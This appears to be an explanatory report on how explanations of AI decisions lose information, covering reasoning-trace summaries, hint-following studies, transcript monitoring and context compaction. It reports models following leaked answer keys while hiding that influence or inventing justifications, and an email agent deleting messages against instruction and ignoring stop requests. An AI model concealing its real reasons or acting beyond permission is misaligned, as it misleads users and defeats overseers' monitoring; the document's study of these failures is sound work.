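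All of these checks concern statements about the text that the model had read. A person can compare "white jacket" with the original poem, but has no similar way to check whether the model was "planning a rhyme" or "suspecting a test". The verbaliser may invent claims about the model's thoughts just as often, because it is a full language model and could infer a plausible thought that the activation does not contain. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a short account of the method for general readers, advises users to look for themes instead of relying on individual statements, and to confirm findings by other means.

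Descriptions can also miss what the model states openly in its response. In a simulated test of whether Claude would blackmail an engineer, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response, and the descriptions of those tokens revealed this suspicion less often than the model's own words did. Even descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention it.

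Checking the descriptions by other means takes a lot of work but can work well. In one case, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. Claude reported 491 and did not mention the conflicting result. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied on that figure. A separate method of tracing how parts of the network influence an output supported this account. In another case, an early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model produced a Russian word. The researchers suspected faulty training examples and later found some in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

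The method also produces a lot of text. At roughly 500 tokens per activation, describing one layer for every token of a 10,000-token trace would take about five million tokens, so anyone studying a long decision must either sample a few points or have another model summarise the descriptions. That summary could drop the repetitions that help readers tell true statements from false ones, unless it counted them.

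Anthropic has used the method to audit models before release, but considers it impractical for large-scale monitoring during training. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it had become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy techniques that inspect activations directly, because models may come to do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning traces are harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

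## Summaries and answers drawn from a reasoning trace

Most people who use a commercial reasoning model never see its reasoning trace. They get the final answer and sometimes a reasoning summary, a shorter text that the company supplies in place of the trace. Both the answer and the summary can leave out a doubt or an influence that appears in the trace.

### What the companies show

Three developer guides describe the current arrangements in each company's API, the interface developers use to build a model into other software. They are Anthropic's *Thinking* (November 2026 version), OpenAI's *Reasoning models* (June 2026 version) and Google's *Gemini thinking* (June 2026 version).

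| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | Not available | Not available | Not available |
| Summary | Only on request with newer models | Only on request | Only on request |
| Who writes the summary | A different model | A "summarizer", not described further | Not specified |
| Does the reasoning model see it? | No | Not specified | Not specified |
| Reason for withholding the trace | "Preventing misuse" | None given | None given |

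A Claude model never receives the summary of its own reasoning trace, so it can't correct mistakes in the summary. Anthropic says that summaries preserve the key ideas, but doesn't define a key idea. It also doesn't specify what misuse the summaries are meant to prevent. One possibility is that competitors could train their own models on the full traces.

Anthropic has become more restrictive about sharing reasoning traces over the past year. In October 2025, it still returned the full trace for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and a summary for Claude 4 models. In the rare cases where customers needed a full trace from Claude 4, they could contact its sales team. With Claude 5 and later models, developers now receive an empty field unless they request the summary. Omitting the summary makes the answer appear sooner but doesn't lower the price, because customers pay for every token of the full trace. Anthropic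 may also withhold parts of the reasoning for safety reasons, in which case the developer receives only encrypted data.

OpenAI offers concise or detailed summaries, depending on the model, and organisations may have to be verified before using them with its latest models. Its sample summary, for a question about the capital of France, is about 75 words long and includes a passing thought about mentioning the charm of Paris. It is written in the first person, so a reader could easily mistake it for the trace itself. In late November 2026, OpenAI still did not return the reasoning text of its newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra.

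In its guide, Google advises developers who get an unexpected response to study the summary of the model's reasoning and see how the model "arrived at its conclusion". This assumes the summary describes the process faithfully, which it may not. The guide covers models up to Gemini 3.5, so Google's practice may have changed since.

A model can reason without returning a summary. Google may return none for a simple request or for reasoning that involves images. According to a reply in the OpenAI forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, o3 sometimes omits the summary, particularly when the request gives it access to tools. In another thread, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a developer reported that the concise setting had stopped returning any text.

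Newer Claude models can also write short notes to the user between steps of a long task, saying what they have found and what they will do next. The user receives a summary of each note. If the developer has also requested summaries of the reasoning, the two kinds of summary look the same, although the model wrote the notes to inform the user and the reasoning to solve the problem.

In a longer conversation, the model may continue from its full reasoning while the user has only the summary. All three companies can return the full reasoning in encrypted form for the developer to send back with the next request. If the trace from the insurer's model included the postcode but the summary didn't, the postcode could still affect the model's next reply.

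### How the instructions decide what is lost

The companies' guides don't include their summarisers' instructions, but researchers have published prompts for similar work. Sarwar, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Thoughts for Improved Reasoning and Context Pruning*, trained a model to alternate between scratch work and short conclusions. To create the training examples, they cut existing traces wherever words such as "Wait" or "Hmm" appeared and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model summarise each piece. They prompted it to state the piece's most important conclusion, including "any relevant mathematical equations, numerical results, or specific values". A typical piece of 689 tokens became a summary of 103.

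In *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks*, Arabzadeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) wanted to store traces that other models could look up when solving new problems. One of their prompts turns a trace into at most seven steps, with the instruction "Remove failed or irrelevant attempts". Another instead extracts the mistakes, explains why they are tempting and states the correct approach only briefly.

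Suppose that the insurer's model wrote this invented trace:

> She reported it nine days after noticing, and the limit is seven, so the report was late. Wait, she was in hospital for six of those days. If they don't count, she took three days and the claim stands. The policy doesn't explain how the exception works. I'll go with nine days and refuse.

Summarisers following the three prompts might produce something like this:

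| Instruction | Possible summary |
|---|---|
| Give the main conclusions, with numbers | The report came after nine days, against a limit of seven. Without six days in hospital, it would be three. Refuse. |
| Remove failed attempts | The limit is seven days. She took nine. Refuse. |
| Extract the mistakes | It is tempting to leave out the days in hospital, but the full nine days count. |

The model considered the hospital stay and then set it aside, so an instruction to remove failed attempts justifies cutting it from the summary. The case then looks simple, because the abandoned attempt was the only sign that the model nearly reached the opposite conclusion.

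Because the prompt asks for numbers, the summary is more likely to include the six and three days. But the prompt also asks for the most important conclusion of each piece, and the summariser could reduce this to "refuse". Even the version in the table omits the reason for the doubt, which is that the policy doesn't explain its exception. The sentence giving that reason contains no number or conclusion.

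The third prompt's summary keeps the abandoned attempt but presents it as an error. The model never established that the days in hospital count towards the limit. It only proceeded as if they did, so the summary expresses more certainty than the trace, even though it mentions the hospital.

A fixed format also compresses long traces more than short ones. The seven-step versions averaged 239 words for one model's traces, which averaged 1,641 words, and 256 words for another model's, which averaged 3,478, so the ratio of summary length to trace length fell from 0.15 to 0.07. If longer traces contain more changes of mind, which seems likely, the summaries omit the most from the traces that express the most doubt.

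Removing failed attempts can still make sense for Arabzadeh and colleagues' purpose. Four small open models solved more mathematics problems when they could consult the seven-step versions than when they had pieces of the raw traces. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, scored 53.5 per cent with the seven-step versions, 48.1 with raw traces and 45.9 with neither. Larger models gave mixed results. On recent problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 80.0 per cent with raw traces but 73.3 with the seven-step versions. These scores measure how well a text helps with new problems, and a clean method can help even if it doesn't record how the original model reached its answer.

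Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, describes a trace in which the abandoned reasoning was correct. Step-3.5-Flash, an open-weight model, was given an anatomy question with a misleading hint that the answer key gave C. It reasoned that the right main bronchus is wider, shorter and more vertical than the left, which made A correct. It then cited the key and decided to "go with C". A summariser that removed abandoned reasoning would cut the correct anatomy and might keep only the appeal to the answer key. The model's entire answer to the user was the letter C.

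### Hints that appear in the trace but not in the answer

The anatomy question was one of 498 that Young gave to 12 open-weight models, with the same six kinds of hint as in his earlier study. He selected the 10,506 cases where a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. A program then searched each trace and each answer separately for words related to the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

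| Hint words in the trace | Hint words in the answer | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| No | No | 1,236 | 11.8% |
| No | Yes | 48 | 0.5% |

The share of cases in which hint words appeared only in the trace ranged from 19.6 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7 per cent for Step-3.5-Flash. Five models were above 80 per cent, and six were below 45 per cent. The share was highest for hints claiming that the model had given the same answer before.

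| Hint | Cases | Hint words only in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 652 | 72.2% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 3,239 | 62.7% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,854 | 56.2% |
| Hidden tags mark this answer as correct | 1,538 | 55.4% |
| A visual pattern points to this answer | 186 | 40.9% |
| A professor favours this answer | 2,037 | 38.7% |

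Young also read more than 60 cases closely. In most of those from models that rarely mentioned the hint, the answer was only a letter. The omissions were more elaborate in two answers to a question about diabetic patients with urinary catheters. Step-3.5-Flash identified option B as medically correct in its trace, then chose D "as indicated by the provided answer key", but did not mention that someone had obtained the key without permission. DeepSeek-R1 also noted a reason to choose B, but its answer argued for D on the grounds that diabetic patients produce more dilute urine, which leaves fewer mineral deposits on a catheter. According to Young, this argument did not appear in the trace.

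The DeepSeek answer is the most troubling of these for anyone who relies on explanations. Its argument about urine looks like a reason, and a reader could check every step without discovering that the model had a hint. When a model answers with only a letter, the reader can at least see that it has given no reasons.

### How much the 55 per cent can bear

Young regards keyword matching as a cautious measure because it misses paraphrases. Some of his examples suggest that it also misses plain acknowledgements. His keywords for the hint about unauthorised access are "unauthorized", "stolen", "leaked" and "confidential". The passage he quotes from the catheter answer contains none of these, although it cites "the provided answer key" as its source. He also quotes an answer by Qwen3.5-27B as an example of openness because it gave "to satisfy the automated grading system" as the reason for choosing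 D. The quoted words include "grading" but none of the three keywords for that hint, which are "grader", "scoring" and "evaluation". The program may have found a keyword elsewhere in these answers, but it could have counted such answers as silent.

Traces can also match the keyword lists by accident, because the lists include ordinary words such as "source", "sequence", "pattern" and "consistent", which a model might well use in answering a science question. Traces are typically 4,000 to 5,000 tokens long, and answers can be a single letter. If a keyword appeared by chance once every 5,000 tokens, a trace of 4,500 tokens would have a 59 per cent chance of containing it, while an answer of 100 tokens would have a 2 per cent chance. Even a deliberate match may mean only that the model repeated the question, including the hint, before working on it.

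Young found that traces were about equally long whether or not the answer mentioned the hint. This rules out the explanation that longer deliberation leads to more omission. But this comparison is only between traces, and a trace of thousands of tokens still has more room to mention the hint than a short answer does.

The numbers also don't show that models remove the hint selectively on the way from trace to answer. Hint words appeared in 87.8 per cent of traces and 32.8 per cent of answers. If the two had nothing to do with each other, the expected number of cases with hint words only in the trace would be

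> cases × (share of traces with hint words) × (share of answers without them)

which is 6,194. The observed number, 5,820, is 374 lower. So the answers mention the hint somewhat more often when the trace does, as one would expect if models usually carried some of their reasoning over.

Young acknowledges this and puts more weight on the imbalance between the two kinds of mismatch. For each case with hint words only in the answer, there were 121 with hint words only in the trace, compared with about 15 if the two texts were unrelated. But this imbalance doesn't support the argument either. The number of cases with hint words only in the answer was also 374 lower than expected, at 48 instead of 422. Subtracting 374 from both counts makes the ratio between them much bigger. The ratio is therefore 121 to 1 because traces contain hint words far more often than answers do and because the two texts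 tend to agree.

The comparison between models partly measures how much each one writes in its answer. GPT-OSS-120B followed a hint in 819 cases and never used a hint word in its answers, but Young found that it usually responded to the grader hint with only a letter. Such an answer may be a poor explanation, but it leaves out every reason, so it isn't evidence that the model singled out the hint for removal.

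A model can also score high because its trace is informative. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged hints in its traces more often than any other model in Young's earlier study, yet here it has the third-highest rate of omitting them from its answers, at 92.5 per cent. A model that mentioned the hint in neither its trace nor its answer would score zero on this measure and appear perfectly open.

Differences between hints partly reflect differences between models. The professor's hint has the lowest omission rate overall, but DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale left it out of the answer in 80 of 82 cases. The low average is partly due to DeepSeek-R1, which followed the professor 328 times and usually mentions hints in its answers. The choice of keywords also affects the rates, because a model can't easily discuss the professor's opinion without writing "professor" but can easily write "earlier" instead of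 "previously".

In 6.5 per cent of cases, the response hit a length limit, which may have cut off an acknowledgement at the end. Excluding these cases could lower the overall rate by about three percentage points at most. The limit matters more for Step-3.5-Flash, which reached it in 27 per cent of its cases.

The exact figure of 55.4 per cent is therefore not very reliable, and it doesn't measure how often models hide something on purpose. Young hypothesises that the omissions come from training that rewards only the final answer, which would favour a clean presentation. He also quotes a trace in which GPT-OSS-120B planned not to "explicitly state 'D is false'", so at least one omission was part of the model's written plan.

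Despite these objections, many answers plainly don't mention the hint, and someone who reads only the answers will miss influences that the traces mention. The large differences between models are probably also real, at least in what users receive. When asked what share of Americans thought it very important to have free media without government censorship, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-R1 both followed a hint from a stolen answer key. GPT-OSS-120B answered "B", while DeepSeek-R1 attributed its answer to the unauthorised access, which at least gives the user a reason to distrust it.

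OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) supports the same conclusion without counting keywords. The researchers had one model monitor another's work for behaviour such as cheating or relying on a hint. In almost every setting, the monitor did substantially better with the trace than with only the actions and answers. They also asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used the hint. The replies alone helped the monitor less than the new traces the models wrote while preparing them. A trace still gives a monitor more text than an answer does, so this evidence doesn't show whether answers are less informative because of concealment or brevity either.

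### Measuring a trace through its summary

Young could search the full traces because he used open-weight models. With a model whose API returns only a summary, a missing hint has two possible explanations. The model may not have written about it, or the summariser may have left it out. Provided that the summariser never invents an acknowledgement,

> acknowledgement rate in summaries = (rate in traces) × (share of acknowledgements the summariser keeps)

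If 30 per cent of the summaries acknowledge the hint, it could be that 30 per cent of the traces did and the summariser kept every mention, or that 90 per cent did and the summariser dropped two out of three. The model would usually leave the hint out of its reasoning in the first case and usually acknowledge it in the second, but a researcher with only the summaries could not tell which was true. Collecting more summaries would make the 30 per cent figure more precise but would not help to distinguish the two cases.

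The summariser can also create differences that have nothing to do with the reasoning. With Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models, the first few lines that the API returns are more detailed than the rest, whereas with Claude Mythos Preview the output is summarised from the start. If both models mentioned a hint in their first sentence, it might therefore appear only in the older model's output, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the newer model was less open. In its 2025 guide, Anthropic also warned that summarisation behaviour could change, so the same test might give different results a few months apart even if the reasoning model stayed the same.

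A researcher might try to avoid the summariser by asking the model to write out its reasoning in the answer. Anthropic advises against this and warns that some of its models may refuse. Even if a model complied, it would write a new text for the user, which could leave things out, as Young found answers can.

Researchers therefore tend to study models whose full traces they can read. In December 2025, OpenAI compared its own models with three others that gave access to the full trace: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek model. By then, Anthropic had already released several Claude models newer than 3.7 Sonnet. Outside researchers have the least direct evidence about the reasoning of the closed models that many people use.

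Comparing full traces with their summaries would show how much the summariser removes. Sarwar and colleagues did something close to this with mathematics problems. Their model, Llama-Nemotron-8B, deleted each stretch of scratch work as soon as it had written the conclusion, and continued from the conclusions alone. This cut memory use by about 85 per cent, but average accuracy over seven tests fell from 73.6 to 67.2 per cent. The loss was small on some tests, but on AIME problems from 2024 accuracy fell from 63.3 to 46.7 per cent. That test has only 30 questions, so the drop amounts to five questions.

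The researchers give two likely causes. Cutting traces at words such as "Wait" sometimes splits a step, and the Llama summaries used for training may have omitted or misstated a conclusion.

A human reader would probably lose more than the model did. The model computed its internal states for each conclusion while it still had the scratch work, and it kept those states, which can hold information missing from the words. The experiment tested whether the model could still solve the problem, but a summary could preserve everything needed for the right answer and still omit the hint or the doubt that a reader would want to know about.

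Open-weight models would allow a more direct test. Researchers could plant a hint, collect the traces that acknowledge it, have another model summarise them and count the summaries that still mention it. If 60 out of 100 did, a 30 per cent acknowledgement rate in that summariser's output would suggest a rate of about 50 per cent in the traces. The correction would apply only to that summariser and similar traces, not to a commercial service. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have both the traces and the summaries from their own products, so they could run the same test.

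## Summarising long records of an agent's actions

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, such as clicking, typing, running programs and reading the results. The record of a single task can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts (Docent)*, which announced a tool for studying such records. A company that wants to know how people use its agents has far more text than a model can read at once, so it can have a model summarise each record separately and then summarise the summaries.

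### Summaries of summaries

This method comes from work on novels. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) used versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole books, although the model could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. A program cut each book into sections. The model summarised each section, then summarised groups of these summaries, and so on until only one summary was left. Since a later section may make little sense on its own, the model also received earlier summaries from the same level.

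The summaries often left out important details. One version's best summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* begins with his election in 2008 and omits his childhood and marriage, which a person's summary includes. Another version's summary contains the sentence "He introduces Laura" and mentions that she has breast cancer, without identifying her. A reader could trace Laura down through the levels to the original passage, but couldn't find Obama's childhood this way because the summary doesn't mention it.

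### What one interaction can't reveal

In February 2025, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues described in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* how Anthropic applied hierarchical summarisation to monitor customers' use of Claude models that operate computers. They also drew on decision-focused summarisation, the approach used in Hsu and Tan's DecSum.

The system first condenses each interaction, which can contain up to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and screenshots, to a few hundred tokens. This summary records what the user wanted and what happened in the real world as a result. Hundreds of these summaries fit into a single prompt, so a model can write a report on everything one user has done. The report breaks down the kinds of use, analyses possible harms and cites representative interactions for a person to check. The model also assigns a level of harm, which helps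 staff decide what to review.

The reports can reveal harm that is invisible in any single interaction. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a web page may be testing the page or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. Suppose one account sends 300 requests, each to click an advertisement for the same company on a different site. A classifier that scores the requests one at a time may flag none of them, but a report on all 300 makes the repetition obvious.

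Summarising each interaction separately and then writing a report from the summaries works only if the summaries keep the detail that the interactions share, such as an advertiser's name. If each summary records only that Claude "clicked a button as asked", the model writing the report receives 300 harmless lines. The name hardly matters in any one interaction, so a summariser working on that interaction alone is likely to leave it out.

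Anthropic's staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals. They rated 96 per cent accurate enough and 98 per cent complete enough for deciding whether the use was harmful. A summary passed if its rating was at least "Mostly", which allowed minor faults. These results are good, but they don't show whether the summaries kept details like the advertiser's name, because the raters judged one interaction at a time. The sample included simulated attacks as well as real use, and the post doesn't give separate results for harmful interactions. If most of the sample was harmless, the pass rates for harmful interactions could be lower than the overall rates.

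The summaries came from a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in 2024. Newer models would probably summarise the same interactions better, though people now give agents longer and more complicated tasks. The summaries also had a narrow purpose. A summary can be complete enough for Anthropic to decide that an account needs a closer look, yet omit what its owner would need to contest a ban.

Sumers and colleagues found reports on whole accounts harder to check because these reports contain broader inferences. Reviewers read each report first and, if they agreed that it indicated a possible violation, read the interactions it cited and a random sample of others. The random sample was a sensible precaution, since the model chose the citations. The researchers describe the reports as highly reliable but give no figure. Their procedure was much better suited to catching false alarms than missed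 harms, because reviewers had no reason to open the interactions behind a report that contained nothing suspicious.

### How small losses add up

Losses compound from one level of summary to the next, as they do between a model's computation and its reader. If a fact has a 95 per cent chance of surviving each level, its chance of surviving three is 0.95³, or about 0.857.

The insurance decision depends on five facts: the date the policyholder noticed the damage, the date she reported it, the seven-day limit, the exception for hospital stays and her own stay in hospital. If the five survive or drop out independently, the chance that all of them reach the final text is

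> 0.857⁵ = 0.463

So a system that keeps 95 per cent of facts at each level would lose at least one of the five more than half the time.

Facts are rarely independent, though. If all five were in one sentence that the summariser either kept or dropped whole, the chance of keeping them all would be 0.857, but the chance of losing them all would be 0.143 instead of almost zero. Limited space also makes facts dependent. If a summary had room for only four of the five, and each had an 80 per cent chance of inclusion, the chance of keeping them all would be zero, not the 0.328 obtained by multiplying the five chances.

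A fact that appears in many summaries is more likely to reach the final report. The click farm appears in 300, so the report will probably mention it even if a few of them omit the advertisement. A single attempt to buy a component for explosives appears in only one, and if that summary is bad, it could hide the attempt from the model writing the report. Anthropic's system did flag attempts of this kind, although its instructions had not specifically covered them.

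The calculation also assumes the same chance of survival at every level. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, tested this with 20 project decisions, such as a client's veto on a particular database, scattered through a conversation of 88 turns. They had a model summarise the conversation, added more work, had the model summarise the result, and repeated the process. The last two columns below are calculated from their averages over five runs.

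| Round | Total compression | Decisions kept | Kept from the previous round | Expected at a constant 91% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| 2 | 17 to 1 | 62% | 68% | 83% |
| 3 | 31 to 1 | 46% | 74% | 75% |

The second round did the most damage, even though it less than doubled the total compression. The first round probably saved most of its space by cutting chatter, leaving the second little to cut except decisions. Anyone who tested only the first round would have been far too optimistic about the third.

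### Tools for studying many transcripts

Researchers use similar methods to find out why agents fail. In *Gym-Anything*, a 2026 project that turns ordinary software into test environments, a model summarised each run. It then looked for recurring behaviours in mixed batches of summaries, merged those behaviours into a list of 15, and checked each run's summary against the list. *Gym-Anything* reports that agents abandoned the program's graphical interface for other tools in 38 per cent of failed runs and 19 per cent of successful ones.

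An agent may switch tools because it is already stuck, so switching may not have caused the failures. The percentages are also based only on switches mentioned in the summaries. If summaries of failed runs described the agent's difficulties in more detail, that alone could produce part of the gap.

*Hodoscope* (2026) describes a system that deliberately reduces each action to its general intent, such as "search for relevant function definition", so that it can group similar actions from different projects. Without this step, the groups tend to reflect the project an agent was working on. But this can remove the details that make an action wrong. Deleting a temporary file and deleting a customer's records, for example, have much the same general intent. Hodoscope uses the summaries only for grouping and keeps the original details available to the researcher.

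Transluce's tool, Docent, produces a final report that cites the runs behind each claim. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes how one step can apply a question to each transcript separately and another can then group the answers. However, Transluce's *Docent Agent* warns that a step can cite only the items passed directly to it, not those cited in earlier steps. If the grouping step received only the answers, its citations would lead to those answers, and a reader would have to go back another step to reach the transcripts.

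Docent helped explain why OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points below the older GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at the command line. According to an account on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, the drop was due to time-outs, which affected 49 per cent of the newer model's runs and 29 per cent of the older one's. A finding like this is fairly easy to confirm, because anyone with the logs can count the time-outs without relying on a summary.

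Many findings are harder to count, so the tool used to find them needs testing. The UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs built Inspect Scout, which runs "scanners" over thousands of transcripts to find particular events, such as a model refusing a task. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* advises researchers to read some transcripts before designing a scanner, then compare a subset of its results with correct answers. Subjective questions, such as whether an output was harmful, may require several people to supply those answers. The paper behind the guide, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), says the field still has many open questions.

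### When the agent works from the summary

In these examples, a bad summary misleads people studying the agent after it has acted. A summary of the agent's own history can also change what it does next. A model can take in only a limited amount of input, called its context window, and the history of a long task may exceed it. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) estimates that well under 100 screenshots can fill a window of 200,000 tokens. To make room, the software around the agent has a model summarise the history, deletes most or all of the original from the window and lets the agent continue from the summary. Developers call this compaction.

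In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. It had behaved well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction, and the agent began deleting emails. Simon Willison reproduced her account on his weblog and described her messages telling the agent to stop, which it ignored.

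In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, when a message such as "continue" prompted it to carry on, it deleted emails without permission in 30 of 100 sessions. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the instruction (37 per cent) and 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8 per cent). The sessions combined 20 random starting points with five follow-up messages, so they amount to fewer than 100 independent trials, but the difference is large.

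Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The repetition may not have worked every time because the summary could also misstate the task. In one session, the summary changed a request to suggest deletions into a plan to delete promotional emails and spam.

The same researchers planted instructions in long histories from three other settings, and the summarisers kept only 17 per cent of them on average. This result probably overstates the problem for ordinary chats. To make one of the three collections long enough, they joined about 128 separate conversations into each history, and a summary could reasonably omit an instruction from the first conversation because it no longer seemed to apply. However, no summariser kept more than 28.6 per cent of the constraints that occurred naturally in a set of programming tasks.

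Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, extracted 269 constraints that real users had set before a compaction in 44 coding sessions. The next summary kept 81 per cent of them. It lost 6.2 per cent of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9 per cent of those about how to work and 36.8 per cent of those about what to leave alone. A model judged whether each constraint had survived, and a second judge put the overall loss at 24.5 per cent rather than 19 per cent.

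Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing such a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task. An agent can often recover what it was building by rereading its files, but an instruction not to touch something may exist only in the conversation. In a separate test, agents had to rebuild a program and were forbidden to copy the original, use the internet or wrap the original in new code. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these three rules and the tenth omitted 1.93. Part of the increase may arise because only some runs reached a tenth summary, and the models differed both in how often they wrote summaries and in how many rules they omitted. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary, compared with 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

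The agents that cheated began doing so before the first compaction, so the lost rules did not explain their cheating. The losses were not visible in the scores either, as compacting earlier, and therefore more often, made no measurable difference to the performance of Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

A lost instruction affects the agent's explanation as well as its conduct. Suppose a manager tells the insurer's agent not to refuse any claim involving a hospital stay until she has read it. After a compaction that drops this instruction, the agent refuses the kitchen-floor claim and cites the late report. The explanation may be entirely faithful, because the instruction no longer influenced the decision. But it omits that the agent had no authority to refuse the claim, and asking the agent for more detail won't help if the instruction is no longer in its context.

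Keeping the full history in a separate file makes it possible to recover details lost in a summary. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) reports a small test in which a model read a document containing twelve facts. The model recalled between 33 and 56 per cent of them when summaries overwrote its memory, and about 95 per cent when it could look up the original text. The model was tiny by current standards, so the exact figures mean little. The test also included a direct question about each fact, whereas an agent that has lost an instruction may have no reason to look for it.

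Putting the instructions back into the context automatically is safer than relying on the model to keep them in its summary. Anthropic's suggested prompt for compaction requires the summary to include all user instructions verbatim. That should help, but the models in Salle and colleagues' experiments dropped many constraints even though the prompt asked for those that should persist. Wang and colleagues instead had a small model read each user message as it arrived and add any constraint to a separate list, which the software attached to every summary. The list kept between 90 and 95 per cent of the planted constraints. On questions with two possible answers, the share of responses that obeyed the constraint rose from about 54 per cent to between 93 and 96 per cent.

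The small model processes only the user's messages, so the method takes little compute but can protect only information in those messages. It would pick out the manager's instruction about hospital stays, but if the agent had found the hospital exception in the policy document, the next summary could still drop it.

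## Which facts an explanation must keep

A developer has to decide which facts are material before protecting them from a summariser. The answer depends on the reader, because an applicant, an appeal judge and an auditor may use the same explanation for different purposes.

### Three tests applied to one refusal

A fact is material under a reversal test if changing it would have reversed the decision, under a reliance test if the model used it, and under a contest test if the affected person needs it to challenge the result.

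These tests can disagree even in a simple case. Suppose a city's housing office uses a model that adds up points against each application for rent support and refuses any with 50 or more. One applicant has 65. The brackets show what her total would be if the fact were different.

| Fact in the file | Points against her | Would changing it reverse the refusal? | Did the model rely on it? | Does she need it to contest the refusal? |
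|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings of €17,000, over the limit of €16,000 | 30 | Yes (35) | Yes | Yes |
| No payslip for June | 25 | Yes (40) | Yes | Yes |
| Two changes of address in a year | 10 | No (55) | Yes | No |
| Four years' residence in the city (five would take off 20 points) | 0 | Yes (45) | Arguably not | No |
| The savings figure comes from a bank statement 14 months old | 0 | No (65) | No | Yes |

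All three tests pick out the savings and the missing payslip. Only the reliance test clearly picks out the changes of address, which added points without affecting the result. A fifth year of residence would have reversed the refusal, but she has lived in the city for four years and can't dispute that length of residence.

The age of the bank statement matters only for contesting the decision. The model uses the amount but not the date, so a different date would not change the decision. But the applicant's savings have since fallen to €9,000, and if the refusal letter gave the date, she would know to send a newer statement. The hospital stay in the insurance case is similar. If the insurer's model ignored it, neither the reversal test nor the reliance test would identify it.

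The reversal test can also miss facts that change the decision only in combination. If the office refused applications at 35 points instead of 50, no single change in the table would reverse this refusal, so the test would find no material facts. The office would have to look for combinations, such as lower savings together with a June payslip.

A developer can check for reversal, and to some extent for reliance, by changing the input and running the model again. Applying the contest test requires knowledge from outside the model, including the rules on rent support and what the applicant probably already knows.

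### The case for a few reasons

Research on how people explain things to each other supports leaving most facts out. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 social science publications on explanation and concluded that people who ask why something happened want to know why it happened instead of some alternative, which he calls the foil. They rarely expect a complete list of causes, and they are good at choosing one or two from very many.

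A short answer can be complete if the question is narrow enough. *Explainable AI* (2017) cites the philosopher Peter Lipton's argument that someone who explains "Why P rather than Q?" needs to understand only the difference between the two cases. If the applicant asks why the office refused her instead of approving her, the savings and the payslip are good answers. If she asks why it approved a neighbour whose file was identical except for a June payslip, the savings are not part of the answer because both applicants have the same amount.

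The writer of a refusal letter therefore has to guess the foil. Approval is the obvious guess, but an applicant who suspects discrimination may be comparing herself with someone else. Miller treats explanation as part of a conversation or other interaction. In a conversation the applicant could ask another question, but a letter doesn't allow that.

Miller also warns that cognitive biases influence which causes people select. An organisation explaining its own decision also has interests and may prefer the reason that is hardest to dispute. Miller's findings are good evidence that people want short explanations, but much weaker evidence that the decision-maker should choose what goes into them.

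*Semantics and explanation* (2020) notes that counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have had to be different for another outcome, fit Miller's account well. But the paper also argues that, with deep neural networks, they produce adversarial examples, which are inputs where a small change flips the output for no sensible reason. Suppose the refusal would have been reversed if the applicant had written "St" instead of "Street" in her address. She would have strong grounds for complaining about the model, but she still would not know whether she qualified for support.

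### The case for every influence

An auditor checking the whole system needs more than one or two causes per decision. The changes of address made no difference to this applicant, but the same 10 points would lead to the refusal of any application that had between 40 and 49 points without them. Even in those cases, a letter limited to the two largest causes might well omit the changes of address. If people fleeing violent partners move more often than others, the model could be refusing them more often, and an auditor could read thousands of accurate letters without finding out why.

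*Correct but Incomplete*, a paper for the 2026 European Conference on Information Retrieval, argues that a reasoning trace can be logically correct and still omit a key fact the model used. The researchers gave six language models arithmetic, factual and multiple-choice questions with a key fact added to the prompt. Accuracy rose by 11 to 36 per cent, but the models left the fact out of otherwise sound traces in up to 56 per cent of cases.

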